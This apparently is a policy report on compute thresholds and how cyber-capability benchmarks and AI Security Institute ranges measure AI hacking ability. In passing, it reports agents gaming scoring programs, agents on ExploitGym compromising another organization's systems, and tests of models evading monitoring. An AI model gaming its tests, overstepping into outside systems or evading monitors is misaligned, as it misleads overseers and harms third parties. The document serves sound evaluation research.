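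Sources disagree about whether to count compute used outside pre-training. Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training. They argued that fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of, and that measuring it again for every modified version would be impractical. They also cited estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Gains of that size are a good reason to test for these improvements and to doubt the compute count as a measure of capability.

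*DeepSeek V4*, an unsigned online summary, reports that DeepSeek used more than 10% as much compute for post-training its V3.2 model as for pre-training it. If the company did the same for V4-Pro, the model's total training compute would be about 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would move it from just under the EU threshold to just over it.

Specialised fine-tuning can matter more than either figure suggests. In *CyberFactory*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 3.5, a general model with 17 billion active parameters, to imitate GLM-5.2's work on known vulnerabilities. They gave GLM-5.2 written instructions on how to investigate a vulnerability and kept only the runs that passed an automatic check. Qwen's CyberGym score rose from 29.6% to 58.1%, with an hour allowed per task. GLM-5.2 scored 43.3% under the same conditions, and Kimi K2.7, a general model with 32 billion active parameters,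 scored 51.7%.

This is a form of distillation, in which a developer trains one model (the student) on the output of another (the teacher). The student's count doesn't include the operations used to train the teacher. The student's own training was also small. Each step processed at most 32 sequences of 131,072 tokens, or about 4.3 × 10¹⁷ operations by the 6ND formula. Yang and colleagues' account of the training doesn't give the number of steps, but 10,000 steps would take 4.3 × 10²¹ operations, less than a two-thousandth of the EU threshold.

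CyberGym resembles the tasks in the student's training, so the result doesn't show that the model could carry out a whole attack. Security training can also fail to transfer. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) compares models that share a starting point and finds that further training on coding sometimes clearly improved their results on interactive hacking puzzles and sometimes made them much worse. The results depended on what the model practised, which a count of training operations doesn't measure.

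Very small models can do well on narrower tests. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) describes a specialised model with 4 billion parameters that beat the far larger DeepSeek-V3 on multiple-choice questions about security. Such questions test knowledge that a criminal can also get from a textbook, so a high score is much weaker evidence of danger than a working exploit.

Better methods also reduce the compute needed for general ability. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that a base model with 8 or 16 billion active parameters performs about as well as V4-Pro's base model, which has 49 billion. If both were trained on the same number of tokens, the newer model needed at most a third of the training operations. DeepSeek attributes part of the improvement to better data.

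Finally, users can use more computing power when they run the model, by letting it reason for longer or try again. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, notes that existing thresholds don't count this computing power, and suggests that an ability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ training operations might need only 10²⁴ with enough computation at run time. This hundredfold reduction is illustrative and probably doesn't hold for every task. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) cautions that an older model may be unable to make good use of that much extra computing power. In AISI's simulated network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for 11 of the 32 steps and then stalled.

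Counting run-time computing toward the legal total would be awkward anyway. Running a model takes roughly two operations per active parameter per token, so a 100-million-token attack by GLM-5.2 would use about 8 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a millionth of the EU threshold. Attacks counted separately would never reach the threshold, and a total across all uses would mostly measure how popular the model was.

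### Heim and Koessler against Hooker

Heim and Koessler proposed training compute as an "initial filter", not as the way to decide which models are dangerous. A developer whose model crossed the threshold would have to notify the government and test the model, and the test results would determine which precautions it had to take. They thought cyber tests and other capability evaluations measured risk better, but were harder to carry out and unavailable at the planning stage. They also considered compute difficult to game, because cutting it makes a model worse if methods are held constant. By contrast, a developer can tune a model to score badly on a particular benchmark without making it much less useful.

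In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) called the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argued that no government had justified its choice of number and that researchers had a poor record of predicting which abilities would appear at which scale. She also pointed to small models that beat much larger ones. Aya 23, for example, outperformed BLOOM with 4.5% as many parameters.

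That comparison is weaker than it looks because training compute depends on the amount of data as well as the number of parameters, so a small model trained on much more data can use as many operations as a large one. Aya 23 was also the newer model. The example shows that a fixed compute threshold goes out of date, but it is weaker evidence about whether compute matters among models built at the same time with the same methods.

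Heim and Koessler accepted that better algorithms would weaken the link between training compute and capability, but expected this to happen gradually. For cyber, events since 2024 favor Hooker's view. A new post-training recipe can change a model's standing within months, and the 28.5-point gain from CyberFactory required no new pre-training.

Missing a dangerous small model is also worse than flagging a harmless large one. Flagging a harmless model leads only to some unnecessary testing, but if the filter misses a dangerous one, nobody is obliged to run the later tests that could correct the error. Heim and Koessler's two-stage design works well only if the first stage misses few models of concern, and GLM-5.3 would fall well below the American threshold.

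*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes a good case for still using compute thresholds in registration rules, where the worst result of a badly placed threshold is some extra paperwork. It adds that compute and cost may be the only workable measures until governments can evaluate models well. AISI and CAISI can now do a fair amount of this evaluation, but only on finished models.

### Moving the threshold or replacing it

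Feldgoise and Dohmen, the CSET analysts who preferred a compute threshold for the January 2024 draft, wanted the government to keep revising the threshold. They also described a hypothetical model that passes the threshold in several successive rounds of training and becomes dangerous only in the last. A single review at the start would miss that change.

It isn't clear whether the threshold should be raised or lowered. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, but cheaper chips and the growing number of large models are reasons to raise it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and that 81 would exceed 10²⁶. The American threshold would have to fall to about a fifteenth of its level to cover GLM-5, and it would then also cover a great many models that are irrelevant to hacking risk. The FRONTIER Act would allow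 officials to raise the threshold but not lower it.

Some proposals for international agreements add a separate limit for post-training. One proposal discussed in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) would prohibit training that uses more than 10²⁴ operations in total or more than 10²³ in post-training. These limits are far stricter than any law now in force, but 10,000 steps of the CyberFactory training would use less than a twentieth of the post-training limit.

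Hooker preferred a threshold that adjusts each year to a percentile of the models released, combined with an index of several measures. This would keep the number of covered models manageable, but a dangerous model could drop out of scope as its competitors improved. The EU's standard of "high-impact capabilities" has the same weakness.

In its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule*, the Center for Data Innovation, part of the think tank ITIF, asked officials to replace the compute trigger with reporting thresholds based on performance, and to update them as models and risks changed. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out that the EU's benchmark criterion could already catch a distilled model that stayed under 10²⁵ operations. Executive Order 14409 relies on a cyber benchmark alone.

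A threshold based on performance tracks the danger much better than one based on training compute, but performance can't be measured in time for a rule that covers planned training, and someone has to test a model to find out whether the law covers it. Basic screening can be inexpensive. Running AISI's 70 short tasks five times each, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, takes at most 875 million tokens. That would cost roughly $400 at the price AISI estimated for GLM-5.2's network attacks, about $46 per 100 million tokens. Building good tasks and paying people to draw out everything a model can do costs far more.

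## What cyber capability tests measure

A cyber test records whether a model completed certain tasks under certain conditions. Testers have to infer from those results what the model could do to a hospital or a bank. This is easier when the tasks resemble real attacks, but realistic tasks take longer to build, so testers have fewer of them. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) combines many existing tests and sorts them into knowledge questions, two styles of hacking competition, simulated networks and privacy tests.

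### Knowledge questions

In the simplest test, the model answers multiple-choice questions about security. The score is the percentage it gets right, and random guessing yields about 25% when each question has four options. In some versions, the model writes its own answers and a second model grades them.

These tests are cheap and easy to repeat. However, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) that it is hard to write questions that a model can't answer from memory and that still reflect offensive skill. For example, a model may know the name of every common web flaw and still be unable to run a scanning tool, make sense of an unexpected error and try something else.

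### Capture-the-flag puzzles

Capture-the-flag (CTF) puzzles come from hacking competitions. The organizers hide a short string of text, the flag, behind a deliberate weakness in a program, website or encrypted file. A model gets a description of the puzzle, access to the target and usually a command line. It succeeds if it produces the flag, so nobody has to judge the quality of its work. Cybench, a benchmark from 2024, contains 40 such puzzles from professional-level competitions.

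Rodriguez and colleagues used 50 puzzles that the testing company Pattern Labs had kept private, so the answers were unlikely to be in the model's training data. They gave an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash a goal, some details of the environment and 30 turns, each limited to one command. It solved 11 puzzles: both of the trivial ones, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. It often got the syntax of a command wrong or kept trying small variations of an approach that had already failed. Thirty commands is also a tight limit for a hard puzzle, so some of the failures may reflect the limit more than the model's ability.

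AISI's 70 short tasks are similar. They span four difficulty levels and cover vulnerability research, web attacks, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

CTF puzzles can also measure how much a model helps a person, but the results go out of date quickly. RAND had people attempt a set of challenges with AI assistance. Most struggled, almost nobody solved the harder ones, and the benefit from the AI was statistically insignificant. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agents solved every challenge in under an hour with little guidance. These models were newer and also worked largely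 alone, so the comparison can't show how much each change contributed. But a regulator who relied on the first experiment would soon have underestimated how much novices gain from AI.

Even a hard puzzle is artificial in that someone designed it to have a solution, and the solver knows that. A real attacker may spend weeks on a server that has no usable flaw.

### Measuring difficulty in human hours

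AISI estimates how long each task would take a human expert, because a count of solved tasks means little without a measure of their difficulty. It then calculates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a given reliability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, using up to 2.5 million tokens per task. The 16 minutes describe the task's difficulty, and the model may take more or less time.

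To calculate a horizon, researchers commonly fit a curve on which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply the success rate p drops as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives t = h × (1/4)^(1/β). If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so 16 minutes at 80% reliability would correspond to 64 minutes at 50%.

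This makes it easy to misread comparisons. The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* reports that in an earlier competition, Cyber Apocalypse, AI agents had a 50% success rate on tasks that took the top 1% of human competitors about 1.3 hours. On the curve above, that corresponds to about 20 minutes at an 80% success rate, which is much closer to the 16 minutes than 1.3 hours suggests. The tasks and the people also differed, so even the converted figures are only loosely comparable.

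In February 2026, AISI estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. In November 2025, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. At the faster rate, a 16-minute horizon would take about 26 months to reach 12 hours, the length of AISI's longest task. Yet within a year of Sonnet 4.5's release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had solved all six of the suite's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth when AISI removed the token limit.

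AISI can therefore no longer use the suite to measure how far the strongest models' abilities extend. The task lengths are also less precise than figures in minutes suggest, because AISI timed people on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It has few human timings for the six longest tasks. Without the token limit, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The trend does have some outside support, as AISI calculated from METR's data that the horizon for general software tasks doubled about every 4.2 months over the same period.

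### Flaws in real software

Some benchmarks use flaws that programmers introduced by accident, instead of the planted flaws in capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges. *CyberGym* (2025) collects 1,507 known vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. The model gets the source code and a written description of the flaw, and has to produce an input that triggers it. A program then runs the input on the versions from before and after the fix, and the model passes if the input triggers the flaw only in the older version.

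A success shows that the model can follow a described bug through a large body of unfamiliar code. But the model has been told what to look for, and taking control of a program usually requires much more than making it crash. Later benchmarks address these two limitations. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) has 920 tasks in which the model must find the flaw, trigger it and write a patch. *ExploitGym* (2026) has 898 tasks that start from a known flaw and require a working attack. Its targets are ordinary programs, the Linux kernel, and V8, which runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Testers can switch the targets' defenses on or off to measure how much of a score depends on missing protection.

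ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, has only 41 tasks, all on V8 flaws from after 2023, but it gives credit for partial progress. A model first reaches the faulty code and makes it crash, then gains the ability to read and write the program's memory, then redirects the program, and finally runs arbitrary code, the step that gives an attacker control.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows why it is useful to record each step. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. But it did not reach the final step on any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models reached it on 20 on average. A law with a threshold of 30% would cover Kimi K3 even though it completed no exploits, while a law that counted only complete exploits would give it a zero. That zero would not prove that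 Kimi K3 can never complete an exploit. If the 41 flaws are a fair sample of similar flaws, a model with a true success rate of 7% would still fail on all of them about one time in twenty.

Benchmarks of this kind sometimes turn up flaws that their designers didn't know about. Work on CyberGym led to the discovery of 34 zero-days and 18 cases in which an official patch had not fully fixed the problem.

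### Attacks on simulated networks

A cyber range tests whether a model can combine these skills. The model gets a goal and a foothold or connection, then must explore the network, gain access to more machines and reach the target without help.

The Last Ones, the UK AISI test on which GLM-5.2 stalled, is a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. Testers usually give a model 10 attempts of up to 100 million tokens each, then count the steps it completed and how often it finished all 32. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and finished once in 10 attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the best two finished 6 and 7 times out of 10. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. One success in 10 attempts is enough to support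 that claim, but the success rate remains very uncertain, with the usual 95% confidence interval running from below 1% to about 45%.

A second range, Cooling Tower, includes an industrial control system. The Decoder reports that in April 2026, Mythos Preview stalled in the office network before reaching the industrial part. The April test therefore did not measure its ability to attack industrial equipment. A later version of the same model completed the whole range in 3 of 10 attempts.

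AISI then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no route planted by its designers for the attacker to find. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. The range has separate networks for office work, administration and research, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automatic protection on its machines. The model had to gain administrative control of the research network's Windows systems without advice on how to do so.

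AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, succeeded in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an infrastructure fault ended its twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Headlines about a five-hour, $50 break-in refer to GPT-6.2 Astra's best run.

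The models formed hypotheses about the systems, ran experiments on them and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges. This is probably the test's most important finding, because a model that does original research doesn't have to rely on weaknesses that others have already described.

A misconfigured router in the test setup also let the models reach protected internal services from the start, without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. They still had no passwords, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that they in effect started as an attacker who already had a foothold. The result is therefore strong evidence about moving through a hardened network but weak evidence about getting into one. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately.

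### How fast the tests wear out

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can't separate them or measure further progress. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months on Zero Energy and expected it to last, but both Astra models solved it the first time AISI used it. Stanford's 2026 AI Index warned that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months" (quoted in Axios, *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, 2026).

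The table lists earlier results alongside the most recent ones. The newer CyberGym and GPT-5.5 figures come from Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks*, and Astra's ExploitGym score comes from noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Test | Earlier result | Recent high result | State of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | About 20% (best at launch, 2025) | 85.6% (GPT-5.5-Cyber) | Nearly saturated; CyberGym-E2E covers more stages |
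| ExploitBench | 32% (Kimi K3) | 100% (GPT-6 Astra) | Saturated; OpenAI built a newer set |
| ExploitGym | 25.95% (GPT-5.5) | 42.4% (GPT-6 Astra) | Still separates models |
| AISI's six longest tasks | – | All six, every time (Mythos Preview) | Saturated, even with a token limit |
| The Last Ones | No completions before April 2026 | 7 of 10 attempts | Close to saturated; AISI built harder ranges |
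| Zero Energy | No successes (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 12 of 12 attempts (GPT-6.2 Astra) | Saturated for the Astra models; AISI plans a new version |

A saturated test is still useful for weaker models. The Last Ones, for example, clearly separates Kimi K3 from GLM-5.2. A regulator that only wants to know whether a model has passed a fixed level of danger also doesn't need a test that the best models fail. A saturated test is less useful when officials want to know how far above that level a model is, or whether it has reached a higher one.

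A perfect score on 41 known flaws in one browser component could not establish that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was "Critical" for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, the company's internal policy on dangerous capabilities. A model is Critical if it can develop working zero-day exploits of every severity for many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

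According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company suspected that ExploitBench's answers might have reached the training data, so it assembled 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public between June and August 2026. It also had experts direct Astra at a hardened browser and operating system, where the model found previously unknown flaws and combined them into complete attacks. OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical. AISI's later result supports the second condition.

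### Memorized answers and shortcuts

noze gives Astra's score on the 20 newer flaws as 39%. The obvious reading of the fall from 100% is that the model had memorized many of the older answers. That may be true, but the newer flaws could also be harder, since Chrome's engineers keep adding defenses, and 20 tasks from one component is a small sample. Memory can't explain everything the model did, either. During the test it discovered two zero-days and used them in an exploit, and nobody had published an answer for it to remember.

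A model may have seen the answers to any benchmark made from public vulnerabilities during training, because the fix, the discussion and sometimes a complete exploit are on the internet. To avoid this, testers can use private puzzles, as Rodriguez and colleagues did, or vulnerabilities that became public after the model's training ended. Neither option works indefinitely, because the next model's training data may include those puzzles or vulnerabilities.

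A memorized exploit is still some evidence of danger. Many organizations install updates late, so a criminal can use a working attack on last year's flaw whether the model derived it or remembered it. Contamination mainly makes results on known flaws an unreliable guide to how a model would do on unknown ones. That matters a great deal for a threshold like OpenAI's, which mentions zero-days, and less for a law about help to ordinary criminals.

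A model with internet access can also look up the answer during the test, or exploit a fault in the scoring program instead of doing the task. CAISI used an automated tool to search the logs of its own agent tests and found examples of both. The resulting score overstates the skill the test was meant to measure, but the behavior may still be worrying, as when agents running ExploitGym compromised another organization's systems.

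### Defenders, alarms and simplified networks

The Last Ones has no defenders, and models face no penalty for triggering security alerts. Zero Energy has automatic protection on its machines, but no human or AI watches for intruders and responds to them. AISI therefore has no evidence yet on whether the Astra models could go unnoticed in a company that monitors its network.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes experiments in which Claude Opus 4.6 attacks a network while a second AI agent defends it. In a business network of 13 machines, the attacker won even with a defender present. Against one defender, it needed just over 12 hours and took full control of 6 machines. Against another, based on a model called alias2-mini, it needed less than five hours and took full control of 11. These are single runs, and an AI defender is not equivalent to a security team. But they suggest that results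 can depend substantially on the defender, which tests on undefended ranges do not measure.

The networks differ from real ones in other ways too. Zero Energy is small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the forgotten old systems that most companies accumulate. Zorz adds that AISI had to turn off one of Windows' stronger password protections because it didn't work well in the simulation, and that the systems lacked patches from September 2026 onward. Some of these differences helped the models, but the lack of users and old systems probably made their work harder, since real employees click on bad links and forgotten systems often have known flaws.

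AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra 12 times on one network, Zero Energy, and the model succeeded every time. If the runs are independent, this implies with 95% confidence that the model would succeed on Zero Energy at least 78% of the time. The result doesn't establish a success rate against company networks in general, because the model might fail every time on a different network.

Testers don't agree on what a hardened target is, either. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside testing company Irregular, judged that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". OpenAI reported complete attacks on a hardened browser, and AISI reported the takeover of a hardened network. All three can be right if they tested different products with different protections. But OpenAI's Critical threshold depends on the word "hardened", and a legal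 definition that used the word would need to list the protections a target must have to qualify.

### Which stage of an attack gets cheaper

Most of these benchmarks focus on finding and exploiting flaws. But a real attack has other stages, and if one of them is the bottleneck, improvement elsewhere may make little difference. To address this problem, Rodriguez and colleagues based their framework on a standard seven-stage model of an attack: studying the target, preparing the tools, delivering them, exploiting a flaw, installing a lasting foothold, controlling the compromised machines remotely, and achieving the attacker's goal, such as stealing data.

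Researchers drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with data on past incidents, to select seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing, malware, denial of service and zero-day attacks. They then used incident records and interviews with experts to identify the stages that take attackers the most time, effort or expertise. They chose tests aimed at those stages to estimate how much a model reduces the time, effort or expertise each one requires.

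Suppose a break-in takes a criminal group 200 hours: 20 to study the target, 100 to develop an exploit, 60 to stay hidden while moving through the network and 20 to copy the data. A model that makes exploit development ten times faster saves 90 hours. Speeding up exploit development further can save at most another 10 hours, while halving the work of staying hidden would save 30. For a group that normally buys its exploits, faster exploit development might save some money but no time.

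Gemini 2.0 Flash had a success rate of 40% on operational security, which includes avoiding detection, 30% on developing malware, about 11% on gathering information and 6.25% on exploiting vulnerabilities. The researchers judged that the model would mostly help attackers work faster and at larger scale, without giving them breakthrough abilities. They also argued that testers paid too much attention to exploitation and too little to evasion and keeping access.

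Exploitation was the weak stage in 2025, but evasion now appears to be. Irregular, which supplied the DeepMind puzzles under its former name, found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 100% of its challenges in vulnerability research and exploitation and 100% in network attack simulation. The model scored 52% on evasion, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. The two companies' scores come from different sets of tasks, so they are not directly comparable.

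This makes the missing alarms more serious. If a model evades detection 52% of the time and can retry freely, its chance of evading it at least once in three independent attempts is 1 − 0.48³, or about 89%. On a network where the first failure alerts a competent security team, the model may get only one attempt. An undefended range therefore overstates the models' abilities most at the stage where they are weakest.

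The framework is a better guide to danger than a single score because it connects test results to something an attacker cares about. Its main weakness is that the results for Gemini are solve rates, and someone still has to decide how many hours a 6.25% solve rate saves a particular group. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates are subjective and depend on context. A regulator could more easily use the method to choose which tests to run than to set a legal threshold.

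### Capabilities outside the task list

The 2024 draft rule listed seven ways a model might aid malicious cyber activity. The benchmarks that governments and developers now rely on test one of them, vulnerability discovery, in great detail. They provide much less evidence about social engineering, denial of service or corrupting another system's data. Zero Energy, for example, had no employees, so it could hardly test whether a model can trick one into giving up a password.

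Designers know about gaps of that kind and could fill them, but an ability that nobody expects is much harder to plan for. On December 5, 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that, while testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

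Cyber test suites such as AISI's 70 tasks include some cryptography, as do most CTF competitions. These puzzles usually contain a weak cipher or a mistake in using a strong one, and whoever wrote the puzzle knows the solution. Finding a weakness in a cipher that experts trust has no known solution. Testers could still set the problem, since it is often easy to check whether someone has broken a code. However, every model would score zero until one of them found a weakness, and those scores would not show how close any of them was.

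Open-ended testing by experts, such as OpenAI's sessions with a hardened browser, is more likely than a benchmark to find something unexpected. But it produces a finding instead of a score, and another laboratory can't easily repeat it or use it to compare two models. A model that could break trusted ciphers might score no higher on CyberGym than one that couldn't. Its legal status under Executive Order 14409 would then depend on whether the classified benchmark included a task that tested this ability.

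## Why a low score does not show that a capability is absent

Even a benchmark with the right tasks can miss an ability, because a model that fails a task may succeed with a different prompt, set of tools, token limit or number of attempts.

This makes a test result a lower bound. Suppose that s(m, e) is the score of model m with setup e, that testers try a set of setups T, and that attackers will eventually try a larger set A that includes all of T. Then

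max s(m, e) over T ≤ max s(m, e) over A.

Testing a model in more setups can raise its best measured score but never lower it. This score is a lower bound on the model's capability only if the successes are genuine, not looked-up answers or scoring tricks. The bound also doesn't account for luck, which matters when a score is based on only a few attempts.

Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. Poor elicitation can leave a model's score far below its actual capability.

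### Weak scaffolds

*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) lists several tests that badly underestimated what AI models could do. Meta's CyberSecEval 2 originally reported success rates of 5% on one kind of memory flaw and 24% on a harder kind. Google's security team Project Zero raised these to 100% and 76% with straightforward changes to the agent. OpenAI's GPT-4o had solved up to 40% of InterCode-CTF, a set of beginners' hacking puzzles. A later team got the same model to 92% after five weeks of work.

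Petrov and Volkov of Palisade Research, which studies the offensive abilities of AI, wanted to know whether outsiders could study these abilities better than a single in-house team. In March 2025 they ran two contests with the training company Hack The Box to find out. The first lasted 48 hours and had 20 puzzles and a prize pool of $7,500. Palisade set the difficulty so that one of its own agents, React&Plan, would solve about half. React&Plan solved 14, but four of the seven AI agents solved 19. One of those four took about 500 hours to develop and another took 17, so the extra effort made little difference on puzzles this easy.

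The second contest, Cyber Apocalypse, was harder and had 62 challenges. The best outside agent, CAI, solved 20 of them, while Palisade's three agents solved 5, 3 and 2. About two-thirds of the challenges required the agent to interact with another machine, and Palisade had not designed its software for that. An official who saw only Palisade's results would have concluded that AI could solve 8% of the challenges, when CAI had solved 32%. The contest did not require every agent to use the same model, so some of the difference may have another cause, but Petrov and Volkov attribute it to their own software.

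When Palisade invited nine offensive-AI startups to a contest, none accepted. Petrov and Volkov suspect that such companies don't need the publicity. Criminals and intelligence agencies have even less reason to show their best tools, so the winning score in an open contest is also a lower bound on what AI can do.

Official tests can also underestimate a model's capabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that third parties have reportedly used scaffolds to reveal greater cyber capabilities in some models than pre-deployment tests had measured.

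A good scaffold's advantage is partly speed. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) compares scaffolds on Terminal-Bench, a set of general command-line tasks, and finds that most of the gap between them closes when the slower one gets more time. A tester without a good scaffold can therefore make up part of the difference by allowing more time, though that would probably not have been enough for Palisade's agents in the second contest.

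### What $36 of computing can add

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested how much an attacker could improve an agent cheaply, without expert help or a stronger model. They gave a hypothetical attacker eight hours' use of one Nvidia H100 chip, which cost less than $36. They used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight model, and 90 InterCode-CTF puzzles, keeping 36 for the final test and the rest for practice. In a single attempt of up to 20 rounds, the basic agent solved 58% of the test puzzles on average.

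They tried five kinds of improvement:

- making repeated attempts at the same puzzle
- allowing more rounds within each attempt
- having the model read its last failed attempt and rewrite its own instructions
- fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts at the practice puzzles
- having the model redesign the sequence of steps that the agent follows

Rewriting the instructions worked best. Within the $36 budget, it raised the success rate from 58% to more than 81%, a relative increase of more than 40%. The 58% is the rate for one attempt, while the higher figure counts a puzzle as solved if any of several attempts worked. That is a fair comparison for an attacker who can keep trying, but it doesn't mean that each attempt became 40% better. Still, rewriting the instructions also beat simply repeating the attempt, so some of the gain came from learning from failures.

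The fine-tuning used only 33 successful attempts. Five passes through them improved the model's results on the test puzzles, which it had not practised on. After ten passes, its solutions became less varied, and it did worse when it was allowed many tries. More training therefore does not always elicit more capability, and a tester who fine-tunes a model once and sees no gain may have used the wrong amount of training.

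The puzzles came from a competition for high-school students, and Qwen2.5 was far from the strongest model even then. The experiment shows that spending small sums can make a large difference, but testers can't use the 40% to correct other models' scores. Wei and colleagues recommend that testers keep raising the number of attempts and rounds until the score stops improving, and publish the evidence that it has stopped. Testers had allowed 10 attempts for OpenAI's o1, 12 for its o3 and 30 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

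Fine-tuning can also remove most of an apparent decline in capability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 scored below the older Mythos Preview on two tests of evading monitoring. After Anthropic optimized the prompts or fine-tuned the model on successful runs, Mythos 5 came close to the older model's ordinary score. Either Mythos 5 already had a skill that the initial testing missed, or the extra training taught it one. The scores don't show which happened, but both possibilities matter if an attacker could do the same training.

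### Small token budgets

A token budget limits how much a model can read and write during an attempt. Until late 2025, raising it rarely changed cyber results, because models lost track of their work or couldn't recover from mistakes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, reports that this no longer holds. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt on a selection of its private tasks, and the testing company Irregular allowed 1,000 turns on its own tasks. Recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after using between 10 and 50 million tokens.

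Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's illustration, a model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That is 4.6 doublings, so each adds about 5.4 points. Another 10 points would take almost two more doublings, for a total budget of about 180 million tokens. The pattern has to end because no score can pass 100%, but a tester who stops at 2 million tokens can't know where it ends.

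*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models stop improving at cyber tasks as their token budget grows. Ten models, from OpenAI's o3 of April 2025 to Mythos Preview of April 2026, made five attempts at each of 71 tasks. All ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. However, a gain of one percentage point per tenfold increase in budget counted as improvement, so some models may have been barely improving. The software also told the models whether each answer was right. Attackers often have that advantage too, since it is usually obvious when a break-in has worked.

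More tokens don't help on every task. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, the average gain was only 0.3 points when the budget rose from 16,000 tokens to 10 million. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most when the model can check its own work, for example by running an exploit. When scores stop rising as the budget grows, testers have to work out why. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network, Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to stop improving because the task was beyond it, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps. AISI's earlier *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no plateau on simulated networks, and gains of up to 59% between 10 and 100 million tokens.

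A small token budget distorts measures of task length even more, because it cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that an agent uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, and billions on a week's work. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. When the budget rose from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, the length of task that the leading models could complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours to 14.

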